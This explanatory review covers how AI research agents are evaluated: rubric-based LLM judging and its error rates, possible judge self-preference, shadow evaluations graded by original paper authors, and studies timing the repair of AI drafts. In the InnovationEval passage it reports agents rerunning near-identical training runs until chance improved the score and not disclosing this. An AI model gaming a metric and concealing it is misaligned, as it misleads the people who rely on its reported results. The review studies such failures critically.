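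The rubrics work least well on quality and impact. When the 73 criticisms are pooled instead of averaged by paper, the rubrics cover 55 and the judge agrees on 35 of those. The automated grading thus reproduced just under half of what the scientists said about quality. For major weaknesses, it reproduced 104 of 133, or 78%.

For example, one scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge gave full marks on the two relevant items because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. Both were right about what the paper contained, but only the scientist was judging the argument. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics can check necessary conditions, but experts still need to review scientific merit. Shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at their own unpublished project,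 provide that kind of review.

### Why small errors matter under strict grading

Small judge errors already distort strict scores on the ten-item questions in *SWE Atlas*, and longer rubrics make the problem worse. If a judge grades each of 50 items correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, a flawless paper has only about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of passing them all.

*Into the Unknown* has more items than that, about 18 integrity items and 61 direction-specific items per submission, going by the counts in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' reanalysis. With 79 items, the flawless paper's chance drops to 20%. If the errors are random, grading the paper four times raises its chance to 83%, because the judge would have to wrongly fail the same item at least twice, which happens 0.23% of the time for any given item.

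The same formula applies to the agents' own errors. GPT-6-Astra passed 97.8% of its integrity items. If its failures had been spread evenly over its papers, about 67% of the papers would have been clean, and 73% were. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives 12%, but 40% of its papers were clean because its failures were more concentrated.

Judge errors are unlikely to explain why no paper was valid. Even GPT-6-Astra failed about ten direction-specific items per paper on average, and the judge would have to be wrong about every failed item for a paper to be valid. The number of papers that pass the integrity check is less certain, since a paper that failed only one or two items could pass with a slightly different judge.

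Lee and colleagues measured consistency by having two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times each. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| What the four gradings had to agree on | GPT-6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating of an integrity item | 87.6% (85–90) | 92.7% (90–95) |
| Rating of a direction-specific item | 89.7% (88–91) | 94.9% (94–96) |
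| Whether the paper passes the integrity check | 86.5% (79–94) | 69.2% (58–81) |
| Overall grade of the paper | 86.5% (79–94) | 57.7% (47–68) |

Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6-Astra on items but much less consistent on papers. When a judge changes its verdict on an item, the paper's result changes only if the paper passes every other item, and GPT-6-Astra's changes were more often on papers that would have failed anyway. Opus 5.5 is also more lenient, which probably leaves more papers one item away from passing. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6-Astra as the judge because their main result depends on whole papers. GPT-6-Astra is the right choice for consistency, but a judge that fails nearly every paper will be consistent for that reason alone.

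### A judge that grades its own papers

GPT-6-Astra is both the judge and the top-ranked agent, so it may favor papers written in its own style. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics. The table shows the share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
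|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges put OpenAI's agents first by a wide margin, so favoritism can't be the main reason for their lead. Opus 5.5 was more lenient overall, and the failure rate it assigned dropped by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents. That could reflect favoritism toward them, but the difference between developers wasn't statistically significant. In relative terms, the drop was larger for OpenAI's agents, whose rate had little room to fall.

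The results of the stricter test varied more with the judge. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra passed six. No experts have settled the items on which the two disagreed, so it isn't clear which judge is more accurate. The finding that most papers fail holds under both judges, but the figure of 114 depends on the judge that Lee and colleagues chose.

The expert study doesn't resolve this either. It used papers by three of the nine agents and left out GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5, which had the highest item-level scores, so no scientist in the study read the papers that came closest to passing.

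Parts of *Into the Unknown* also seem to predate the final set of agents. The analysis of running times covers 105 submissions, which would fit seven agents, and describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent to pass the integrity check on any paper. The main results cover 135 submissions and include three agents that passed the check on at least one paper. In the running-time analysis, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no sign that an agent did better on papers it spent longer on. They found the same for integrity with all 135 submissions, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect that conclusion.

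### The same gap in other benchmarks

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 scientific tasks, each with fixed data and a list of required files. Average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, but no agent fully completed more than 20.6% of the tasks. On the six electrochemistry tasks, the best average score was 94.9, but no agent fully completed any of them.

Agents' final messages were almost useless for telling successful runs from failed ones. With Claude Code, 90.1% of successful runs ended with a message using the language of completion, but so did 75.5% of failed runs. By these figures, a run that ended with such a message had a 14.5% chance of success, compared with 12.5% for all runs.

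In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, most runs that beat the human reference's final score still failed because they missed a required threshold on some measure or workload. Some passing runs scored no higher than the reference.

*Bank-World* shows how the choice between partial and full credit can change which model comes first. On its 25 single-turn tasks, each model made 200 attempts:

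| Model | Average score | Full passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 (0.363–0.662) | 38.5% (25.5–52.0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 (0.282–0.596) | 42.0% (26.5–58.0) |

Gemini leads on the average and Opus on full passes. The 95% intervals in brackets overlap heavily, so the results don't establish which model is better on either measure. The order reverses because Gemini earned partial credit on 28 attempts and Opus on four. These attempts averaged about 0.9 for both models, so they raised Gemini's average without adding to its full passes.

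Someone who can use only finished work might prefer Opus, while someone who reviews every attempt and can fix small omissions might prefer Gemini, provided they can find what is wrong. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 attempts, Gemini or Grok 4.7 paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. All 15 failed because the grader checked each payment, but a reviewer who checked only the total would have approved them.

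The choice of judge can also change how the models rank. On the multi-turn tasks, in which a simulated bank employee answers questions and changes instructions, Opus averaged 0.538 and Gemini 0.510 when GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge. When Opus was the judge, Gemini scored 0.005 higher than Opus, even though the two judges agreed on 96.4% of the items they graded.

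## Shadow evaluations: the original authors grade the agent's work

Lee and colleagues had scientists set the conditions for a good follow-up in advance, and a language model then applied them. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the main question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's paper themselves, reviewing it as they would a conference submission.

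Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) because they considered ordinary peer review too unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. The original authors have spent months on the research question, so they are harder to impress with a plausible paper. The agent also can't find their answer online.

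### Two questions, six days

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The original authors wrote the research questions for the agents, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credit, a separate GPU budget and full web access. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold.

The first question, from the "Personas" paper, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. One way is to fine-tune a model to be, say, more cheerful and treat the change in its weights as a "cheerful" direction.

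The second question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without being retrained for each table. Its accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differs from the examples it was given. The agent had to design a method that uses TabPFN's internal workings to detect these drops without knowing the right answers.

Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. The median estimate was 30%.

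### The scores and the reasons for them

Both authors rejected the agents' papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas submission, could not see what problem it solved. In the submission's own results, changing the weights worked no better than steering the model's internal activations, an existing method, when both had the same capacity. The five main traits looked hand-picked, and the results did not hold up when the agent expanded the set to ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by the share of words from a list typical of that trait. Since it had fine-tuned the model on text full of those words, a high score might mean only that the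 model had picked up the vocabulary.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, but Nguyen found it nearly identical to earlier methods.

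Part of the explanation for these weaknesses is in the logs. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that, and both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

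### Interesting to the authors, but not necessarily reusable

Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. They also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents fixed crashing GPU machines, ran robustness checks and produced complete papers. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. This fits an earlier test by Kapoor and colleagues, in which a similar agent built and published an iPhone app.

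Despite the praise for the literature reviews, the agents' final papers cited far fewer works than the originals (36 versus 69 for TabPFN, and 16 versus 52 for Personas). Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' engagement with the literature as shallow.

The Personas agent produced the most interesting finding. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa called this significant, though only because it contradicts what researchers in this area would expect.

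It is less clear whether anyone could build on the finding. Africa also suggests in the review that the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment, which is hard to produce anyway, largely because its training sets were small. If so, the finding may be an artifact of weak data, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment with better data before using it.

The TabPFN submission has a similar problem. The only "respectable result" Nguyen found was that the agent's alarm beat two existing methods on artificial data. On real data, the alarm's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.60 (0.5 is random guessing), and the agent did not test the existing methods there. The agent also wrote its own version of one existing method although the original code was public, so even the comparison on artificial data needs checking.

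Neither reviewer said they would build on the agent's work. Nguyen came closest, commenting that researchers will build on it "to the extent that they build on the original works this paper copies". Africa added in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was to create a space of traits that researchers could use to train future personas.

The lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that nothing was reusable, because the authors filled in a conference review form that had no questions about whether they would keep any of the code or how long it would take to repair. The agents did provide a script that reproduces all the results, but Kirgis and colleagues describe the code as a sprawling set of folders instead of reusable components.

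The authors may also gain the least from these drafts. Nguyen already knew from experience that the internal signals the agent tried don't work. Learning this might have saved a newcomer several days, provided they didn't also believe the agent's broader conclusion. Author grading is therefore a good test of whether an agent has advanced the field, but it may understate how useful the agent's work is to newcomers.

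A form could include a more direct question about usefulness. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents' judgment, a reviewer says who would change what they do or believe if a proposed experiment gave a clear answer, with options ranging from nobody to people working on several topics.

### Finding faults and weighing them

The agents could get feedback on their drafts from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. These self-reviews never recommended acceptance, and the final ones contained many of the authors' criticisms:

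| Submission | Author's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and are "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | Measuring traits by vocabulary may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | A 40-line hedged passage argues with hypothetical reviewers |
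| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The method is nearly the same as earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf and weak |

The authors' reviews and the self-reviews differed mainly in how much importance they gave each fault. The authors treated the choice of data as one of the most damaging problems, while the self-reviews listed it among many minor ones. The agents then gave the criticisms similar weight. They mostly responded to serious objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which didn't fix the experiments and probably made the papers harder to read. Africa gave the Personas submission the lowest possible score for clarity.

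The self-reviews were also too generous. Most were "Weak Reject", which suggests a paper needs improvement, whereas the authors' scores suggested starting again. One external AI reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

This comparison has the same weakness as the expert check in *Into the Unknown*. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. Testing whether the self-reviews can recognize good work would require running them on strong papers too.

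Judgments of originality may be especially unreliable. In *rTaste*, two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether 415 proposed experiments were distinct from existing work. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 387 as distinct and GPT-6.1 Sol classified 298, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### What this suggests about fixed weights

Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest a problem with fixing rubric weights in advance, as PaperBench does, though they didn't test rubrics. How much a fault matters depends on what the paper claims.

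Suppose a rubric for the TabPFN question gives 10% of its weight to testing on enough real data. One paper uses only artificial data and claims only that its alarm works there. Another uses the same data to claim that no alarm based on the model's internals can work. Both lose 10%, but the first has a useful result with a limited scope, while the second has no support for its main conclusion. A weight of 60% would be about right for the second and far too harsh for the first.

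As in *MLR-Bench*, averaging separate criteria can also hide a fatal flaw. Nguyen gave the TabPFN submission the lowest possible overall score even though it scored above the minimum on three of the four criteria.

Fixed weights could also encourage agents to work on the wrong faults. Suppose ten small items are worth 2% each and take an hour in total to fix, while the item on real data is worth 10% and takes two days. An agent optimizing for its score will fix the small items first, and if it is short of time it may never address the data item.

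A grader could instead identify the paper's main conclusion first and then decide which failed items undermine it. That would require judgment that the self-reviews lacked, so a human expert might have to do this even if a language model grades the individual items.

### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the same failures also appeared in two pilot runs and in a later repeat with another model. But all five runs used the same two questions, so they provide little evidence about how agents would do on other topics. Kirgis and colleagues also note that agents might do better on incremental research that needs less creativity.

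Another objection is that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had their own approach to the question. Africa's side comment about missing the point of the original paper shows how this could matter, since an agent could answer the question well without sharing the original authors' aims. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

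Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents' papers were unambiguously poor. They also published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the agents' work. But they withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs from their August revision because the original paper was still unpublished, so outsiders could check only one of the two submissions. The specific faults in the reviews are better evidence than the scores. A reader can see that a few failed signals can't rule out all others, even without trusting Nguyen to be impartial.

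In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the study's leaders say they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result. A blind comparison would also help, with other experts reviewing the agent's paper alongside a human paper on the same question without knowing which is which.

The scaffold may also have held the agents back. Cong Lu, who helped create AI Scientist, an earlier system that writes research papers, thought the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold would easily have solved some of their problems. Lu's comments appeared in a Nature news story that Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. The OpenClaw bug also forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time.

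To test this objection, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The agent again ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution and reported a negative result. It did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but it mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

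The repeat with Codex makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it doesn't rule out Lu's suggestion, because Codex is also a general-purpose scaffold, not one designed for research. Kirgis and colleagues themselves judged that this run made no new contribution, and they report no scores for it from the original authors.

The task itself may have encouraged weak papers. Human researchers can drop a project that isn't working, but the agents had to submit something and couldn't simply report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues say this may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result.

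### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no follow-up shadow evaluation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The original results may already be out of date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

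The closest later test is InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Agents had up to 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper, without access to the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, but they didn't fully match its improvement either.

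InnovationEval measures performance with a fixed metric, so it doesn't show what the paper's authors would have thought of the agents' ideas. It does show a problem that Kirgis and colleagues didn't find. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this. By contrast, the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed. This may be because the models were mostly different, but a fixed metric may also encourage this kind of cheating, because a lucky run raises the score directly.

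In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its rubric. The test is closer to a shadow evaluation in that Epoch knows the work well, but a rubric average still doesn't show which missing items matter most.

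Even a successful shadow evaluation would not test whether agents can choose a research question, because the original authors give them one. People still mostly choose what to study. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects at AI companies, but people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

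New models also have to be tested on new questions, because the Personas paper is now public and an agent could find the authors' answer online or remember it from training. Each new test therefore requires another unpublished paper whose authors are willing to spend days reviewing an AI's attempt at it.

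## How long it takes to repair an AI draft

The authors who reviewed the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations explained what was wrong with them, but not how long the problems would take to fix. The closest direct measure of repair time comes from METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, which covers 15 drafts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Those drafts were software rather than research.

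### Fifteen drafts, none ready to merge

METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Maintainers had already solved each issue, taking between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent got the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix. METR then ran the human solution's tests, which the agent hadn't seen, on the agent's draft. The draft had to pass every test and couldn't earn partial credit, unlike on RE-Bench.

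The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs (95% interval: ±19 percentage points). METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of these drafts by hand to judge whether the project could merge them (add them to its code) without substantial extra work. None was ready to merge, although four had passed the tests.

| Type of failure | Drafts that failed the tests (11) | Drafts that passed (4) |
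|---|---:|---:|
| Core functionality is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every draft had at least three of these problems, and three of the 15 had all five. The hidden tests mainly check core functionality. On the other four criteria, the drafts that passed the tests did about as badly as those that failed, although four drafts are too few for a close comparison.

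### Failed drafts may still save time

METR also estimated how long a person would need to get each draft ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 drafts and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests. The 11 that failed must therefore have averaged

(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11 ≈ 48 minutes.

The original work took 78 minutes on average. Not counting review time, a draft that passed the tests would save about 52 minutes, and one that failed would save about 30. Failed drafts account for about three fifths of the total time saved because most drafts failed, although they earned no credit on the tests.

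METR estimated that one draft that failed its tests would take less time to repair than another that worked. For the first, the agent had to make Hypothesis generate test data for type aliases, which are new names for existing data types. Its code worked for ordinary aliases but failed the tests because it ignored any special rules that the user had registered for an alias. METR estimated that repairing everything, including the missing tests and documentation, would take 20 minutes. For the second, the agent wrote a working function for stdlib that applies an operation to each item in a list, but the tests, documentation and formatting were poor. METR estimated that repairing this draft would take 30 minutes.

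These estimates are rough, as METR stresses, and the sample is tiny. METR's staff made them by comparing each draft with the finished human solution, not by repairing the drafts, and the projects' maintainers weren't involved. In practice, someone repairing a draft has no finished solution to compare it with and may need longer. The 78 minutes is also an average over all the issues. If the agent mostly passed the tests on shorter issues, its successful drafts saved less than 52 minutes and the others saved more than 30.

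The estimates also leave out the time needed to review a draft before repairing it. If a review takes 30 minutes, the failed drafts save almost no time and the successful ones save 22 minutes.

How well the numbers apply to research depends on what the code is for. Both projects have strict standards for tests, documentation and style. A researcher who needs a script for one experiment may ignore most of those standards and could use some of the drafts as they are. But a subtle error in the script's core matters more to the researcher, because it can change the conclusion without causing a crash.

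### How a high-scoring draft can cost time

Reuse value, the time saved after review and repair, can be negative even for a draft with a high score. Suppose a researcher wants to compare two new training methods with an old one, and doing the work from scratch would take 20 hours. Draft G covers all three methods and passes 95% of a rubric, but a unit conversion error stops the old method's training too early, so both new methods look better than they are. Draft H leaves out one of the new methods and passes only 65%, but the rest is sound.

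| | Draft G | Draft H |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rubric score | 95% | 65% |
| Time from nothing | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Review time | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Repair time | 19 hours | 8 hours |
| Reuse value | −2 hours | 10 hours |

Repairing draft G takes 19 hours. The researcher spends eight of them on further analysis before noticing that something is wrong, and has to redo all of that analysis. Finding the mistake takes five more hours, and rerunning the experiments takes six.

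If a grader's report had pointed to the mistake, the researcher could have corrected it in an hour and rerun the experiments in six. Draft G's reuse value would then be 10 hours, the same as Draft H's, and its score would not change. The score reflects the weight of the failed items, but the repair time depends on how long the error takes to find and how much other work relies on it.

AI drafts can save time overall even if a few are like G. If a sound draft saves 15 hours and a draft with the same score but a hidden error adds two hours of work, a researcher who can't tell them apart saves time on average as long as fewer than 15 in 17 drafts have such an error. This assumes that the researcher eventually finds every error.

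### What maintainers would merge

METR's reviewers in 2025 weren't maintainers, and they had no human work to grade for comparison. A larger METR study from March 2026 corrects both problems. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches were for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with automated tests, and nearly all had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they weren't told which patches were human.

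The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must reflect differences in taste or changing standards. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

Based on the number of patches that passed for each model, the five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average. Without the adjustment, the share the maintainers accepted was 35 points lower, or about 21%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

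A rejected patch can still be close to finished. The maintainers rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90% even though nearly a third were rejected. But near misses don't explain most of the gap for AI patches. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

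The reasons for rejection show progress that isn't visible in the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only code quality problems, while Sonnet's had more often failed the tests. Code quality problems are usually quicker to fix than a wrong solution, so Opus 4's patches probably needed less repair.

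METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the patch themselves. These are two of the three quantities in reuse value, but METR's write-up reports neither, and the maintainers didn't repair the patches.

The study is also limited to much smaller jobs than the 2025 study. Its human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to reviews the way human contributors normally do, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The most recent model in the study is from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

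### Why saved time is hard to measure

The obvious way to measure the time AI saves is to assign tasks at random to people with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

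METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

If developers hold back the tasks where AI saves the most time, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

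Measuring the hours has also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation, so a task done with AI didn't always have the same result as one done without it. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

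One alternative METR suggests is to give people fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. That removes the incentive to hold tasks back, and it suits research because many people can try to reproduce the same paper.

### Trials of AI-assisted reproduction

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper using the original code and data, look for errors in the code and propose further checks. Human-only teams used no AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

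| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The times cover only teams that succeeded, which makes the AI-led teams look faster. If every failure counts as the full seven hours, the averages become about 100, 120 and 330 minutes.

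AI assistance saved no measurable time, since the 11-minute difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance. AI-assisted teams also found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, a statistically significant difference that a comparison of working time alone would have missed. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that AI had sped up their work, so self-reported time savings are weak evidence.

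The trial provides little evidence about current agents. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led results as a lower bound on what AI could do. People in AI-led teams were also not allowed to read the code, so they could not repair ChatGPT's work as they normally would.

A smaller trial with a newer model found that AI saved a large amount of time. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. The participants again had the original code. They worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex in 25 sessions and without any AI in the other 25.

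The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the sessions with the agent, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. The true saving is probably larger, because five manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and no agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did all the work after the person started it. It helped most often with setting up the software and running the code.

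The agent and the people ran into the same kind of obstacle on the same paper 39 times. The agent recovered better in 11 cases and the people in six, with no difference in the other 22. But when the agent went wrong, it could waste much of the session. In one case it spent a long time on the wrong approach before stopping to ask for help, as its instructions required.

The participants co-authored the study and knew when they were using AI, which could have affected how hard they worked. Nadgir and colleagues checked the reproductions only against the published results, so the study can't show whether the agent made people miss errors, as ChatGPT may have done in the earlier trial. The papers were also fairly easy to rerun, because each had public code and data and needed less than 45 minutes of computing.

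The two trials differ in their models, software, papers and participants, so the change from saving no time to saving half can't be attributed entirely to newer models. Both trials also involved running the original researchers' code, which is much less than PaperBench requires.

### Repairing code written from a paper

In *RepLLM*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) timed the repair of AI drafts in a setting closer to PaperBench's. Their system uses several agents to turn a computer networking paper into a working program. People then corrected the programs for seven papers until each program reproduced its paper's main results.

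| System in the paper | AI writing time | Human repair time | Lines changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRooT | 50 min | 76 min | 1,535 |
| NCFlow | 42 min | 93 min | 53 |
| Rateless IBLT | 38 min | 84 min | 428 |
| NetDice | 63 min | 66 min | 764 |
| SelfStarter | 41 min | 41 min | 208 |
| Teal | 59 min | 23 min | 232 |
| NetChain | 84 min | 54 min | 1,174 |

The repairs took 62 minutes on average. The number of lines changed was a poor predictor of repair time. NCFlow's repair changed the fewest lines but took the longest, at almost two minutes per line, while GRooT's took about three seconds per line. Jiang and colleagues trace the remaining errors in NCFlow and SelfStarter mainly to ambiguous data formats and connections to outside software. Such errors can take a long time to find but only a few lines to fix. Many of NetChain's changes, by contrast, added things the paper didn't specify,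 such as scripts for analyzing performance.

An hour of repair is short compared with the days it can take to replicate a complex system, but Jiang and colleagues didn't have anyone write the same programs from scratch, so the time saved is unknown. They also chose papers with official code, which they used to check the results. A researcher who replicates a paper because its code isn't public has to find errors without official code to check against.

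Three language models also scored the code. RepLLM's drafts averaged 6.18 out of 10, and Claude Code's averaged between 6.05 and 6.34, depending on its settings. The repair times are only for RepLLM's drafts, so they can't show whether higher-scoring code takes less time to repair.

Other estimates of saved time are weaker. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the effort of reproducing experiments on a shared research network to between a quarter and a sixth of what it took without AI. But the researchers estimated the hours without AI from memory of similar past work, and the paper warns against treating the figure as a measured speed-up. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025), two people each reproduced a machine learning paper in about an hour with an AI assistant. That hour excludes the project team's earlier work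 improving the paper's code and documentation on the assistant's advice.

### The missing link between scores and hours

None of these studies measures how much more time a draft saves when its benchmark score is higher. Nadgir and colleagues come closest, because they also tested the model from the trial, at the same reasoning setting, on an updated version of CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing results from existing code. The model scored 97.4% on the benchmark and roughly halved people's working time in the trial. But this comparison covers only one agent. A model that scored 80% might have saved almost as much time, or none if people had to check everything it did.

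In METR's 2025 study, drafts that passed the tests needed about 22 fewer minutes of repair than those that failed. This is the most direct evidence that a better score means less repair work, but the repair times are rough estimates for 15 drafts, and the test results are only pass or fail. The study can't show whether a PaperBench score of 60% is more useful to a researcher than one of 40%.

A direct test would give some researchers AI drafts with different scores for the same paper, have others start from nothing, and time everyone until independent experts accept the result. If each of 20 papers had two drafts to repair and one attempt from nothing, and each attempt took 40 hours, the test would take 2,400 hours. It would cost $240,000 at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders. With only one person per condition, it still couldn't separate differences in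 skill from differences between drafts.
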